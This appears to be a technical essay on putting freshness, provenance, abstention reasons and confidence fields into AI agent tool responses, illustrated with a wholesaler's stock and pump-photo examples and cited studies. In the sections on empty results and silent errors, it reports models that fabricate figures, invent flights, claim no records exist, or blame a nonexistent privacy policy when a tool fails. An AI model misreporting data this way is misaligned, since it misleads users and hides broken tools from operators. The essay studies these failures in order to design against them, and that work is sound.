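# Structured Trust Metadata in AI Agent Tool Outputs: Putting Provenance, Confidence and Freshness in the Response Schema

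## Tool responses, and two ways to make an agent heed their limits

A large language model (LLM) produces text, so another program has to do the work of looking up an order, querying a database or sending an email. Developers therefore give models tools, which are functions that a model can request by name, such as "fetch the stock level of this item". An AI agent is a model that uses tools over several steps. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

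An agent chooses its next step based on what its tools return, and many of those results need a qualification. A figure may be a day old, be an estimate, or cover only half of the records. The tool's code often has access to that information, and developers have two main ways to pass it on. They can write a caution in prose and rely on the model to heed it, or they can add fixed fields to the data and require every result to include them.

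### One call, from request to answer

The host is the program that runs the model. Before each output, the host gives the model a context: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools, and whatever the tools have returned. The model has no other information except what it learned in training. The context has a limited length, measured in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

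Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the exchange between the host and the model. The host sends the model the user's message and the list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that contains a tool's name and some arguments. The model cannot run anything itself, so the host runs the operation, or has a service run it, and adds the output, called the tool response, to the conversation. The host then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which either requests another tool or writes its final answer. The model receives the tool's description and response, but not its code.

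Often the tool belongs to somebody else. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open protocol by which hosts connect models to outside tools and data. The announcement of its July revision put downloads of the main software kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under MCP, a server offers the tools, and the host talks to each server through a separate client. The server gets little information about why a tool is being called. *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) makes it a design principle that the full conversation stays with the host and a server receives only the information it needs.

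### Forty units

Suppose a wholesaler runs an agent to answer its customers. At eight on Tuesday morning, a customer asks whether 30 pumps can arrive by Thursday. The model calls a warehouse tool with the pump's item number. The tool looks the number up in a table that the warehouse system exports every night, and returns "40 units". The host adds this to the context, and the model now has to decide whether to promise delivery.

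The export was created at 6 a.m. on Monday and is now 26 hours old. It is supposed to run nightly, so the latest run is late or has failed. A full day of orders may have left the warehouse since then. Nothing in the response shows the export's age, though the tool's code could have read the date from the file.

The count of 40 may still be right. A day's delay hardly matters if the wholesaler sells three of these pumps a month, but it makes the count nearly useless if fifty ship each day. The count's reliability depends on its freshness, meaning its age relative to how fast the stock changes. The information needed to judge freshness is split between the warehouse server, which has the date but no sign that a promise depends on it, and the model, which has the customer's question but no date.

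tianpan.co's *Your Tool-Result Cache Is a Stale-Data Contract You Never Wrote* (2026), a post on an engineering blog, tells nearly the same story about a cache, a store of recent results that saves the tool from fetching them again. There the tool returns 142 available units, the customer orders, and the warehouse replies that the item has been out of stock since nine that morning. The cached row was four hours old. The post names no company, so the story is best taken as an illustration. Its diagnosis is persuasive all the same. Engineers who inspect the log of such a run find a clean call, a clean response and a confident answer, and they file the mistake as a hallucination, something the model made up. But the model made nothing up. It reasoned correctly from an old number that nobody had labelled as old.

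### The same case under each design

An advisory warning is a caution in ordinary language. The wholesaler's developer could write "stock figures may be out of date" in the system prompt or the tool description, or have the tool add a similar sentence to its response. In each case, the warning works only if the model acts on it.

In the structured design, the developer writes a response schema, a machine-checkable description of the fields and types that a tool response must have, and makes the time of observation a required field. The tool then returns both 40 and 06:00 on Monday, and a response without the time fails the check. The time is one item of trust metadata, the fields that describe how far a reader can rely on a result. Other fields give confidence (how likely a claim is to be correct), provenance (where a value came from and what happened to it since) and, when a tool has no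 answer, the reason. The definition of trust metadata is not yet settled. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, also includes permissions and policy constraints.

The tianpan.co post shows both designs side by side. The structured version adds three fields to the stock figure: the observation time, the data's age in seconds, and an indication that the value came from a cache. The prose version precedes the figure with a one-line warning that the snapshot is four hours old and may not match current stock.

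That line differs from the standing caution in a system prompt, which is the same on every call. The caution applies equally to a count from ten seconds ago and one from last week, so it doesn't help the model tell them apart. The tool's own line gives the actual age, so it carries as much information as the field. It is also handier than a bare timestamp in one respect. FreshContext (2026), the specification of a small project that stamps tool results with dates and scores, points out that language models have no internal clock, and a model that does not have the current time cannot turn "06:00 on Monday" into "26 hours ago".

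The two designs can also be combined. A tool can return both the field and a sentence generated from it. A schema can also require a free-text field, so that every response must contain a caution, though code would struggle to use it.

### Present, true, acted on

The structured design is attractive because honesty about the data seems to be "enforced in the structure" instead of depending on how a model interprets a sentence. The quoted phrase conflates three questions: whether the signal is always present, whether it is true, and whether anything acts on it.

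A schema can be used to check whether the signal is present. JSON Schema (2022), the specification of a widely used schema language, describes its validation keywords as a vocabulary for structural validation, which means they check whether the field exists and whether its value has the right type. Someone still has to run the check. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires a server that declares an output schema to conform to it, but only recommends that clients validate the output. In *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structredContent`*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a programmer reported that the server in Apple's development tool broke this requirement by declaring a schema with a required field and then returning no structured content.

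Optional fields can more easily go missing unnoticed. MCP lets servers attach optional hints to their tools, for instance that a tool only reads data. Looking back on a year of these hints, Model Context Protocol (2026) conceded that making them optional had kept servers easy to write but had left coverage uneven, since many servers ship without them.

A schema can't check whether a value is correct. tianpan.co's *Structured Output Is Not Validated Output* (2026) compares a schema to a type signature, which guarantees that a function returns an integer but not that the integer is right. The post is about model output, but the point also applies to tool output. Suppose the programmer of the warehouse tool fills the time field with the time of the query, which is an easy mistake to make. The response now reads "40 units, observed at 08:00 on Tuesday". It passes validation, but it is worse than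 "40 units" alone because it presents a count of unknown age as new.

Dishonest servers are another problem. During the review of MCP's annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of the protocol, asked what a client could do with a flag it had no reason to trust. Under the resulting specification, clients are to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

An agent can also mistake an accurate signal for an accurate result. The Monday timestamp can be correct even if the 40 is a clerk's miscount. FreshContext's own caveat about its scores is that freshness alone does not prove truth. An accurate result can also come with a poor signal. The Truth Layer's *Why Your AI Agent Needs a Trust Contract*, a newsletter article on company data, gives the example of an accurate number from a pipeline that ran twelve hours late, which a careful reader should still hesitate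 to use.

The model may have "06:00 on Monday" in its context and still promise Thursday delivery. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found that agents often repeat false tool results, and that labels about source and reliability reduce this only modestly. The maintainers of MCP now ask what a client would do differently because of each proposed annotation, and they would leave out of the protocol any annotation for which nobody can name a concrete action. For the warehouse, the client could call a live stock count, tell the customer that the figure is from Monday, or pass the order to a person. The choice can be made by the model or by a gate, which is host code that reads trust metadata and decides whether a next step may run. A gate with the rule "no delivery promise on a count older than twelve hours" would stop the promise regardless of how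 the model interpreted the date. Somebody has to write that rule separately, because it is not part of the schema.

So a schema alone guarantees only that the metadata is present. Making sure that it is true and that the agent acts on it takes separate work. A sentence in the system prompt is also present on every call, as long as the host keeps it there, but a required field means that each response must include a statement about this particular count.

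### What speaks for fields

The first argument for structured metadata is uniformity. The Truth Layer, a newsletter, proposes putting the same machine-readable envelope around every number, whoever asks for it, so that people can set thresholds once for all of them. In its scheme, an agent acts alone on a trust score above 90, pauses and escalates between 70 and 90, and halts below 70. The newsletter doesn't test this design. Still, no such threshold is possible if one tool returns "fairly recent", another returns "as of last night" and a third says nothing about freshness.

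Fields also make testing easier. The tianpan.co post on caches recommends trials in which the stored value is minutes, hours or days old and the true value has since changed. The tester checks whether the agent gave the right answer, disclosed the data's age, and fetched a fresh value once that age passed a stated limit. A team can run such trials only if the log records how old each result was. Sentences could record this too, but someone would have to extract the ages from the wording.

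Probably the strongest argument for a field is that ordinary code can read it. Pydantic AI, a framework for building agents, lets a tool return descriptive content for the model and, separately, a value and metadata that the application can use. A host built this way can compare a timestamp of 06:00 on Monday with the current time before the model writes anything. Anthropic gives developers a related rule of thumb about model output, which is that if they are writing text-matching code to extract a decision from prose, the decision should have been in a schema. The same reasoning applies to a host that has to extract the data's age from a written warning.

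### What speaks for prose

The wholesaler's developer can easily add a sentence to the response without changing a schema or asking the host's developers to support anything, and it will reach any model that reads the response. A new field may not, because off-the-shelf clients will not read a key they weren't built to handle, as MCP's maintainers acknowledge about custom metadata.

Models may also handle natural language better. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports that agents handle natural-language names much more successfully than cryptic identifiers. It recommends error messages that explain what to do next over opaque codes, and finds that no single response format suits every task. The cache post likewise recommends the one-line preamble for agents that reason poorly over arbitrary metadata fields. These are practitioners' judgments, and neither source compares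 a timestamp field with a sentence that gives the same information. The Anthropic guide also recommends strict data models for a tool's inputs and outputs, so it supports both approaches.

Metadata fields and written cautions both lengthen a response, and Anthropic's engineers describe a model's attention as a budget that every additional token depletes. Five metadata fields on each of two hundred stock rows use more tokens than one sentence at the top, but a paragraph of standing cautions on every response also uses tokens and is less informative than the fields.

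Prose is best at explaining. The warehouse tool might return: "Last night's export failed. Twenty of these units are probably reserved for a hospital order. Use the live count for anything due this week." A designer could create a field for each of these facts, but only after thinking of them, and nobody thinks of things like the failed export or the hospital order in advance.

A required field can also push a tool's author to enter a false value when the true one is unknown. If the warehouse table carries no date, the quickest way to pass validation is to enter the time of the query, which produces the false Tuesday timestamp. In prose, the author can write that nobody knows when the warehouse took the count, but a schema allows that answer only if its designer included a value for "unknown".

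## Fields for freshness, provenance and reasons for not answering

A schema can require a time field, but the tool's author still has to know which time to put in it. The wholesaler's count of 40 pumps has three possible times, and only one of them shows how old the count is.

### Three times for one count

The observation time is when a person or program last checked the fact itself. For the value 40, this is 06:00 on Monday, when the export job read the stock ledger. The retrieval time is when the tool fetched the value from storage, here 08:00:00 on Tuesday. The expiry time is when a reader should stop reusing the value and fetch it again.

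If the model reads the response at 08:00:01, an age field measured from retrieval is 1 second, while one measured from observation is 93,601 seconds, or just over 26 hours. Both values are correct, so a developer who asks several tools for "age" without defining it will probably get a mixture of the two. Copies make this worse, because a cache that passes the count on at noon can stamp it with a retrieval time of noon.

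Freshness also depends on how fast the pumps sell. If fifty sell a day and ship evenly round the clock, with no deliveries coming in, about 54 leave in 26 hours (50 × 26/24), more than the recorded stock. If three sell a month, the expected drop in stock over the same 26 hours is about a tenth of a pump.

The same arithmetic gives an expiry time, but the right one depends on the size of the order. The customer wants 30 pumps, so the stock can fall by 10 and still cover the order. At 50 a day, that takes 4.8 hours. For a customer who wants two pumps, it takes about 18 hours. The warehouse server doesn't have the size of the order, so any expiry time it sends is a default, and a reader with a stricter need has to work from the observation time. If a schema has room for only one of the three, it should include the observation time.

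Trusted Shops' *ADR-004* (2026), a decision record for a protocol that lets AI agents check an online shop, includes all three times. Each signal about a shop has a `verifiedAt` date, and the response as a whole has a `timestamp` and an `expires` time, which are 24 hours apart in the example. Agents must query again after the response expires. The new response will have a new timestamp, but `verifiedAt` should change only if somebody has checked the shop again. According to the record, without that date an agent couldn't tell a signal verified yesterday from one verified two years ago.

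Writing the expiry as a date is safer than writing it as a duration. Google's Open Knowledge Format (OKF), a file format for notes that agents write and other agents read, stores a single absolute date in a field called `stale_after`. *Open Knowledge format v0.2 tackles agentic trust* (McVeety and Hormati, 2026) explains that a program can then compare two dates without knowing when anyone read the note. A lifetime of "24 hours" would be ambiguous for the pumps. It would end at 06:00 on Tuesday, before the customer asked, if counted from the export, but at 08:00 on Wednesday if counted from retrieval.

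### Where the 40 came from

The tool's author must know which file the count came from and what produced that file to fill in the observation time. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published PROV, a general model for such histories. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, entities and activities involved in producing, influencing or delivering a thing.

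An entity in PROV is a thing, such as a file or a number, with some fixed aspects. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for what happened. This use of "agent" is older than its use for language models with tools. A derivation links an entity to an earlier one it was made from.

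*PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) gives the example of a newspaper chart about crime. A blogger named Betty suspects an error in the chart and reads its provenance record. The record shows that Derek drew the chart from figures he had grouped by region, using a government dataset and a list of regions. It also names the company he works for. Betty can now tell which steps could have introduced the error and whom to ask.

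The record for the pumps has the same form. The stock ledger as it stood at 06:00 on Monday is an entity. The nightly export is an activity that used the ledger and generated a second entity, the export file. The lookup on Tuesday used the file and generated a third entity, the value 40. The value derives from the file, which derives from the ledger. The export software is an agent that acts on behalf of the warehouse team. If the pumps fail to arrive, an engineer can follow these links back and find that the lookup worked and the export was late.

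An entity in the model needs fixed aspects. The stock table's contents change every night, so the record should point to Monday's version rather than just "the stock table". A process can also use something without the result deriving from it. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. Similarly, the warehouse lookup may read a permissions table to check whether the customer is allowed to see stock levels, but the 40 doesn't derive from that table, and listing it as a source would be misleading.

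Even a complete record of derivations doesn't show whether the source justifies what the agent did. *From Agent Traces to Trust* notes that a tool output can influence a decision without supporting it. The count of 40 influenced the promise to deliver 30 pumps by Thursday, but it was a day old and the pumps sell fast, so it didn't support that promise.

### Quoted, computed and inferred values

A provenance field should also record whether the tool quoted, computed or inferred the value, because a reader checks each kind differently. If the tool copied 40 from a row in the export, the value is quoted, and anyone with the file can compare the two. If the tool subtracted 25 reserved pumps from 65 on the shelf, the value is computed, and a reader needs both inputs and the formula to check it. If a model estimated from three delivery notes that about 40 pumps remain, the value is inferred. Repeating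 the inference may give a different number, and two runs that agree may both be wrong. Inferred values therefore have the greatest need for a stated confidence.

PROV covers only part of this distinction. Its three subtypes of derivation are revision, quotation and primary source, according to the documentation of prov, a software library for writing PROV records. "Quotation" fits the copied row, but the designer has to add labels for computed and inferred values. The library stores every derivation in the same class and marks the subtype with a label, so a quotation without the label looks like any other derivation.

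With these fields, the warehouse response could look like this:

```json
{
  "value": 40,
  "observed_at": "2026-10-05T06:00:00Z",
  "retrieved_at": "2026-10-06T08:00:00Z",
  "refetch_after": "2026-10-06T06:00:00Z",
  "provenance": {
    "kind": "quoted",
    "source": "stock-export/2026-10-05",
    "steps": ["nightly export", "row lookup"],
    "responsible": "warehouse-systems"
  }
}
```

The value had been out of date for two hours when the tool returned it. Calling the tool again would not help, because it would read the same file. The `source` field shows this, so the host can look for a live count instead.

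OKF has a stricter mechanism for computed values, called "attested computation". An agent that writes its own database query for a company's revenue might get a plausible but wrong total, so OKF lets the agent fill in only the parameters of an approved query. The program that runs the query returns a receipt with the query text and the result. A second program, which contains no language model, checks that the query matches the approved one and that the displayed figure matches the receipt. McVeety and Hormati note that an outdated definition of revenue can still pass this check, so OKF records separately whether anyone has confirmed that the definition is current.

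### Why an empty list is ambiguous

When a tool has no value to return, it usually returns an empty list, which can hide the reason. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) queried a commercial people-search service for vice presidents at companies of a certain size. The service returned 28,417 people when the seniority was written as `vp` and none when it was written as `vice_president`. Both responses had HTTP status 200, the standard code for success, and neither contained an error. The service didn't recognise the second term, but its response reads as if no such people exist.

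Text in the response can be just as misleading. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026), which describes add-on components for agents, reports that services also send "Service under maintenance" with status 200, and that agents often treat such a message as the final answer.

Li and colleagues tested whether this depends on how the service publishes its rules. They sent 219 altered calls to services from 27 vendors. When the parameter schema listed the accepted values or formats, all 111 bad calls produced an honest error. When only a prose description stated the rule, 44 of 61 failed silently. Li and colleagues disclose that they are affiliated with Monid, the company whose platform they used to make the calls. Monid's own validator raised 110 of the 111 honest errors, so the contrast mostly shows what a validator can catch when the schema lists accepted values or formats.

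### How agents treat empty results and silent errors

The same team then gave twelve models ordinary questions, such as how many engineers work at US companies. In 94 runs, the last tool response before the answer contained zero rows. The models tried a different search term in 11 of those runs and never found one that worked. In 41% of the 94 runs, they told the user that no such records exist, usually without hedging. In 12%, they invented a figure. One answered the question about engineers with 5 to 7 million, a number from its training rather than the search.

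Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) found an apparently opposite result in *Search Engines Never Say No*. They deleted the relevant articles from a Wikipedia index, put 557 questions to several search agents, and varied what the search tool returned. When it returned ordinary but irrelevant passages, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models abstained in 24% of cases. With an empty list, the share rose to 79%. A short explanation that the index might not contain the answer raised it to 84%, and adding a suggestion to answer "unknown" raised it to 92%. A warning placed above the irrelevant passages raised the share only from 24% to 29%.

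The difference probably comes from the type of question. When someone asks who wrote a book, an empty list leads naturally to the reply "I don't know", but when someone asks how many vice presidents there are, it looks like the answer zero. Stock queries are also about quantities, so an empty list is more dangerous for the wholesaler than the Wikipedia results suggest.

Two newer models in the same experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, nearly always answered anyway. An explained refusal raised their rate of don't-know answers only from 1.4% to 3.2%. They answered from memory and were right on 39% of the questions, a respectable result for public facts. Memory would not help with a stock level, which no model has memorised.

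Definitions also affect these numbers. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four older models responses that were empty, null, malformed or cut short, all marked as successful, and counted 56.6% of the 396 valid answers as fabrication. But the count includes answers such as "no transactions found" after an empty list, which is what an empty list normally means, so the figure reflects the response format at least as much as the models. Singh's other finding doesn't depend on this definition. When the system prompt told the models to protect privacy, the share of answers that attributed the missing data to a nonexistent policy rose from 0.25% to 3.95%. An operator who saw a refusal on privacy grounds might never look for the broken service.

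*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for an explicit signal. The study used 1,024 requests for values in fictional company systems, so no model could know the answers, and made every tool response unusable. Its main analysis covers 688 requests with one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the response had `status: error`, the model never gave a false value or a false excuse. When the response had `status: ok`, it did so in 45.3% of cases with a redacted value, 23.3% with a corrupted one, 18.6% with an outdated or expired one and 8.1% with an empty result. A larger model from the same family judged the answers, and a person checked only 30 of them, but judging errors are unlikely to explain a gap between zero and 45%.

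Tools can also return a plausible value that is wrong, which *Tools Fail* (2024), an early study of the problem, calls a "silent" tool error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) inserted faults into multi-step tasks and recorded whether six models treated the result as a problem. They did so in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20 to 60%. The second figure somewhat overstates how well the models detected wrong values, since they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without any fault. Instructing the models to check each result made no difference.

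Agents in that experiment reached the fault by different routes, which makes them harder to compare. *RITE* (2026), a benchmark for online shopping agents, instead gives each agent the same history up to the faulty response. It pairs that response with versions in which the value is correct or the failure is explicit. This design is better for measuring the effect of an explicit failure signal.

Models also seem to need an explicit option not to answer. Sethi and colleagues added an instruction to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before each answer, and dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Every tool response in their benchmark was unusable, though, so the result doesn't show how often the instruction would make a model reject a good value. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports a similar effect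 for faults that produce no error. With a warning about the result, 70.1% of answers were still wrong, and adding a prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut this to 18.2%. The same prompt had no effect without the warning. Sethi's model could detect the failure without a warning because a redacted value is visibly useless, whereas a wrong number can look ordinary.

### A typed list of reasons

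When a tool does not answer, it returns an abstention reason from a fixed set of values instead of an empty list. Six values cover most lookups, and each needs some detail before anyone can act on it.

| Reason | What happened | Detail to include | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found nothing | The search ran as requested and no record matched | The records searched and the filters applied | Report that nothing matches within that scope |
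| Not searched | The search never ran, or the service rejected or ignored part of the query | The cause, and the accepted values if an argument was wrong | Correct the call and run it |
| Access denied | The caller lacks permission | Who can grant it | Request access or pass the task to a person |
| Timed out | No answer arrived within the limit | Whether and when to retry | Retry a few times, then try another source |
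| Ambiguous query | Several records fit | The matching records | Ask the user which one they mean |
| Outside coverage | The source doesn't hold this kind of record | What it does hold | Use a source that does |

The `vice_president` search belongs under "not searched", because the service never looked for vice presidents. Listing the accepted values lets the agent correct the search instead of guessing. In the SilentProbe tests, Monid's validator returned the name of the faulty parameter and its accepted values, while the vendors' own rejections contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400".

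Sometimes no tool can report that a search never ran. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) describes a flight-booking assistant in which one component signaled that it was ready but the search never started. When the user asked for flights under 30,000 points, the model invented two, and when the user raised the limit, it invented three more. An alternative design in the same system showed an empty table, which at least prompts the user to try again. In such cases the host has to supply the reason for not answering, because no tool ran.

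When a query is ambiguous, the response should list the matching records instead of just giving their number. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested 36 agents with an instruction that fitted two records equally well and a tool that took an irreversible action. Most agents stopped when the search listed both records. When it showed one record and the number of matches, most acted on that record.

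"Access denied" is the hardest reason to report honestly. Some services return "not found" for records that a caller may not see, because a refusal would confirm that the record exists. An agent that relies on such a service will wrongly report that those records don't exist, however good its schema is. Hiding the value while reporting success is no better, judging by the 45.3% of dishonest answers that redacted values produced.

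Even when a tool correctly reports why it couldn't answer, the agent can still handle the failure badly. If the live stock count times out, the agent can reasonably use Monday's export, provided it tells the customer. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark on when agents should not act, similarly passes an agent that labels the parts it couldn't verify and fails one that works around a broken tool and presents the result as complete.

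### One score or several signals

A tool's author could reduce all of this to one number, as The Truth Layer does with its trust score. Trusted Shops considered a score from 0 to 100 and rejected it. According to its decision record, agents would find a score easy to use, but the method behind it would be opaque and political, and shops would optimise for the score instead of for being trustworthy. The protocol instead returns separate signals with their verification dates, and each agent or platform applies its own policy. A personal shopping agent and a company's purchasing agent can then reach different conclusions from the same data.

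A single score also cannot always suit both the delivery agent and the accountant, even if each sets a different threshold. Suppose the wholesaler has two counts of the same pumps: a sensor estimate from ten minutes ago that may be off by a few, and an exact hand count from last week. The delivery agent should accept the estimate and reject the hand count, so its threshold works only if the estimate has the higher score. The accountant, who is closing last week's books, should do the reverse, which requires the hand count to have the higher score.

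The delivery agent can still calculate a score for its own purpose from the separate signals, and McVeety and Hormati expect readers of OKF files to do so if they wish. They left a credibility score out of the format because a score is subjective, doesn't carry over from one reader to another and "goes stale the moment it's written". The dispute is therefore over who should weigh the signals. Separate signals seem to me the better default because only the reader knows what the value is for, although neither Trusted Shops nor Google reports a trial in which agents used both designs. A ready-made score still has some appeal, since a tool's owner usually knows the data best and a small host may have nobody to write a policy.

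OKF v0.2 is the fuller of the two schemes. Its `sources` field lists what a note derives from, with details such as the author and the date of last change. `generated` records who or what wrote the note and when, and `verified` lists later confirmations. Readers can use the `verified` list to sort notes into three tiers: unverified, confirmed only by machines, and reviewed by a person. In Google's example, an executive dashboard shows only figures that a person has reviewed. Trusted Shops has no source field yet, on the grounds that all its signals come from one authority.

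The two formats serve different purposes from a tool response, and OKF has no field for an abstention reason. Its designers list five questions, about origin, trust, freshness, version and method of calculation, but none is about why something is missing. All of its trust fields are also optional. McVeety and Hormati say that absence now carries meaning, since a reader can tell an unverified note from a verified one. But a missing `verified` field may mean that nobody checked the note or that somebody checked it and didn't record it, the same kind of ambiguity as in an empty list. A missing `status` field counts as "stable", so a note gets this favourable label even if its author never considered its status.

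### A field that is always true

A required field can still be uninformative. *ADR-005* (2025), a design record for a set of six MCP tools, gives every response a field called `grounded`, with the comment that it is always true for tool responses. Because its value never varies, the field provides no information about any particular response.

The designers included `grounded` so that its absence would cue the model to add a disclaimer, as instructed, to any answer it gives without calling a tool. The field separates tool answers from answers from memory, but the host already has that information because it ran the tool. The model receives the same assurance of an "audit-ready" result whether the data is from this morning or last year. The response also includes a hash of the data, a short code that changes whenever the data changes, which is far more useful for an audit.

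Other fields can become constant by accident. A tool with the false Tuesday timestamp, for example, reports an age of about zero on every call. A developer can look for such fields by counting the distinct values in a month of logs. Some constant fields are still worth keeping, however. The field for the result of the nightly export may contain "succeeded" thirty times in a row, but it is needed to show when an export has failed.

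## Where a confidence value comes from and what it means

The wholesaler's customers also send photos of broken pumps. A tool identifies the pump model from the photo so that the agent can ship the right seal kit. It returns "P-200" with `confidence: 0.95`. A reader can't use that number without knowing what claim it refers to, what scale it is on and how the tool produced it.

The claim could be that the photo shows a P-200, or that the P-200 seal kit will fit. If the manufacturer changed the seal halfway through production, the first claim can be right and the second wrong. The scale could be a probability, a similarity score, or a grade where anything over 0.9 means "high". The method matters because each way of producing the number fails differently.

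### Five ways to get the number

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It usually gives each class a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. If the photo tool is a classifier, 0.95 is at least an attempt to estimate the probability that the photo shows a P-200. But the classifier has classes only for the pumps in its training data. When a customer photographs a competitor's pump, the classifier still divides the whole probability among those classes.

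A search tool typically returns a similarity score, which it calculates by turning the query and each document into lists of numbers and measuring how close the lists are. A page that says "never use the P-200 for seawater" is close to the query "pump for seawater", so it can score high even though it advises against the pump. *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026) reports that LangChain and LlamaIndex, two toolkits for building LLM applications, filter documents with fixed similarity thresholds, as if the score were a calibrated confidence. On questions that need reasoning, the top score barely separated successful searches from failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.583. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A measure based on the gap between scores reached 0.724 on the same queries, but it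 still only ranks searches. To turn a similarity score into a probability, a developer has to check how often results with that score were relevant.

Developers can also run the same request several times and report how often the answers agree. This works only if an unreliable source gives varying answers. The warehouse lookup would return 40 from the same old export every time, so agreement would be 100%. Some language models are now nearly as repetitive. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, sampled tool calls five times each. For two models from a closed frontier family, 94–96% of the repeated calls were identical, and agreement predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62. The AUROC reached 0.76 to 0.81 for a family with more varied output.

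If the tool contains a language model, the tool can prompt the model to state its confidence. On 139 solutions to hard coding problems, Zhao and colleagues found that this stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.598. They then had a second model judge whether each solution was correct, and the probability it assigned to "yes" had an AUROC of 0.825. Part of the difference comes from asking for a number instead of reading the probability. When the same model did the judging both ways, the probability of its verdict beat a requested score from 0 to 100 by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets.

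It also matters which claim an agent's confidence refers to. In the main experiments of *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents on long tasks rated their confidence that the next step would yield useful information. Early ratings didn't predict whether the task would fail, and two other ways of asking gave the same pattern. An agent can be right that a search will turn up something useful and still get the final answer wrong. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) examined whether the type of tool also affects stated confidence. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) summarise the research as showing that tools that fetch evidence make agents overconfident, while tools that verify can correct this.

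The simplest method is to assign a label according to which part of the code produced the result. Source code published on LM Studio, a platform for running models on one's own computer, does this with three labels. A successful file read or exact text match gets `EXTRACTED`, a search by meaning gets `INFERRED`, and a failed operation or a file read that used a fallback gets `AMBIGUOUS`. A comment in the code describes the label as a "0-1 scale mapped to enum", but the function that assigns it uses no score, only the type of operation, whether it succeeded and whether it used a fallback. The day-old count of 40 pumps would therefore get the best label, `EXTRACTED`, because the tool read the file successfully. The label is in effect a provenance field. It also gives a crashed tool and a doubtful match the same value, so the reader cannot tell why an answer is missing.

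### Calibration and how to measure it

A developer can test a stated probability against results, whatever method produced it. Under the standard definition, given by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a confidence estimate is calibrated if, among all predictions with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. For example, *MICE for CATs* (2025) explains that if a calibrated estimator gives each of a set of cases a probability of about 25%, about 25% of them are positive.

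The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts n results into M groups, called bins, by their stated confidence. For each bin m, which holds n_m results, the tester compares the share that were correct (acc_m) with the average stated confidence (conf_m), and then averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

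Suppose the wholesaler checks 200 photos that the tool marked 0.95 and finds that it identified 160 correctly. All 200 fall into one bin and the share correct is 0.80, so the ECE is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. Eight correct out of ten would have been only weak evidence that the tool's confidence was too high, because a tool that is right 95% of the time will get eight or fewer out of ten about 9% of the time.

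Lin and colleagues warn that the ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a tool marks 100 results 0.6 and gets 80 right, then marks another 100 results 0.9 and gets 70 right. With a separate bin for each confidence value, the gap between confidence and the share correct is 0.2 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.2. With a single bin, the average confidence and the share correct are both 0.75, so the ECE is zero, even though the tool did worse on the results it marked with higher confidence.

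A confidence value can also have a low ECE without being useful. If the photo tool is right 80% of the time overall and marks every photo 0.80, it is perfectly calibrated, but the agent can't tell the good identifications from the bad ones. So a developer needs ECE to check that confidence matches the tool's accuracy, and AUROC to check how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

### What a miscalibrated number costs

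Suppose shipping the right seal kit is worth 1 to the wholesaler and shipping the wrong one costs 9, because the customer's pump stands idle while the kit goes back. If the identification is correct with probability p, the expected value of shipping is p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9, or 10p − 9. This is positive only when p is above 0.9, so below that the agent should ask for a second photo.

At a stated confidence of 0.95, the expected gain is 0.5 per kit, so the agent ships. But the true share is 0.80, which gives an average loss of 1.0 per kit. Over the 200 photos, the agent expects to gain 100 but instead loses 200 (160 − 40 × 9 = −200). If the tool had returned 0.80, the agent would not have shipped any kits based on the photo alone.

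The same error would do no harm if a wrong kit cost only 3. The threshold would then be 0.75, and the agent would be right to ship at either 0.95 or 0.80, though it would earn less than it expected. Whether an ECE of 0.15 is acceptable therefore depends on what the agent gains from a right decision and loses from a wrong one. *MICE for CATs* proposes a measure called expected tool-calling utility, which scores an agent by its gains and losses when it uses a confidence estimate to decide whether to make a call.

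### Adding the tool's uncertainty to the model's

The agent's uncertainty comes from both the photo tool and the model, which may misread the tool's response or pick the wrong kit for the right pump. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025) worked out how to combine these two uncertainties in *Tools in the Loop* using entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. If the tool gives three pump models probabilities of 0.95, 0.025 and 0.025, the entropy is about 0.23 (with natural logarithms). If it gives each pump model a probability of one third, the entropy is about 1.10, the maximum for three options.

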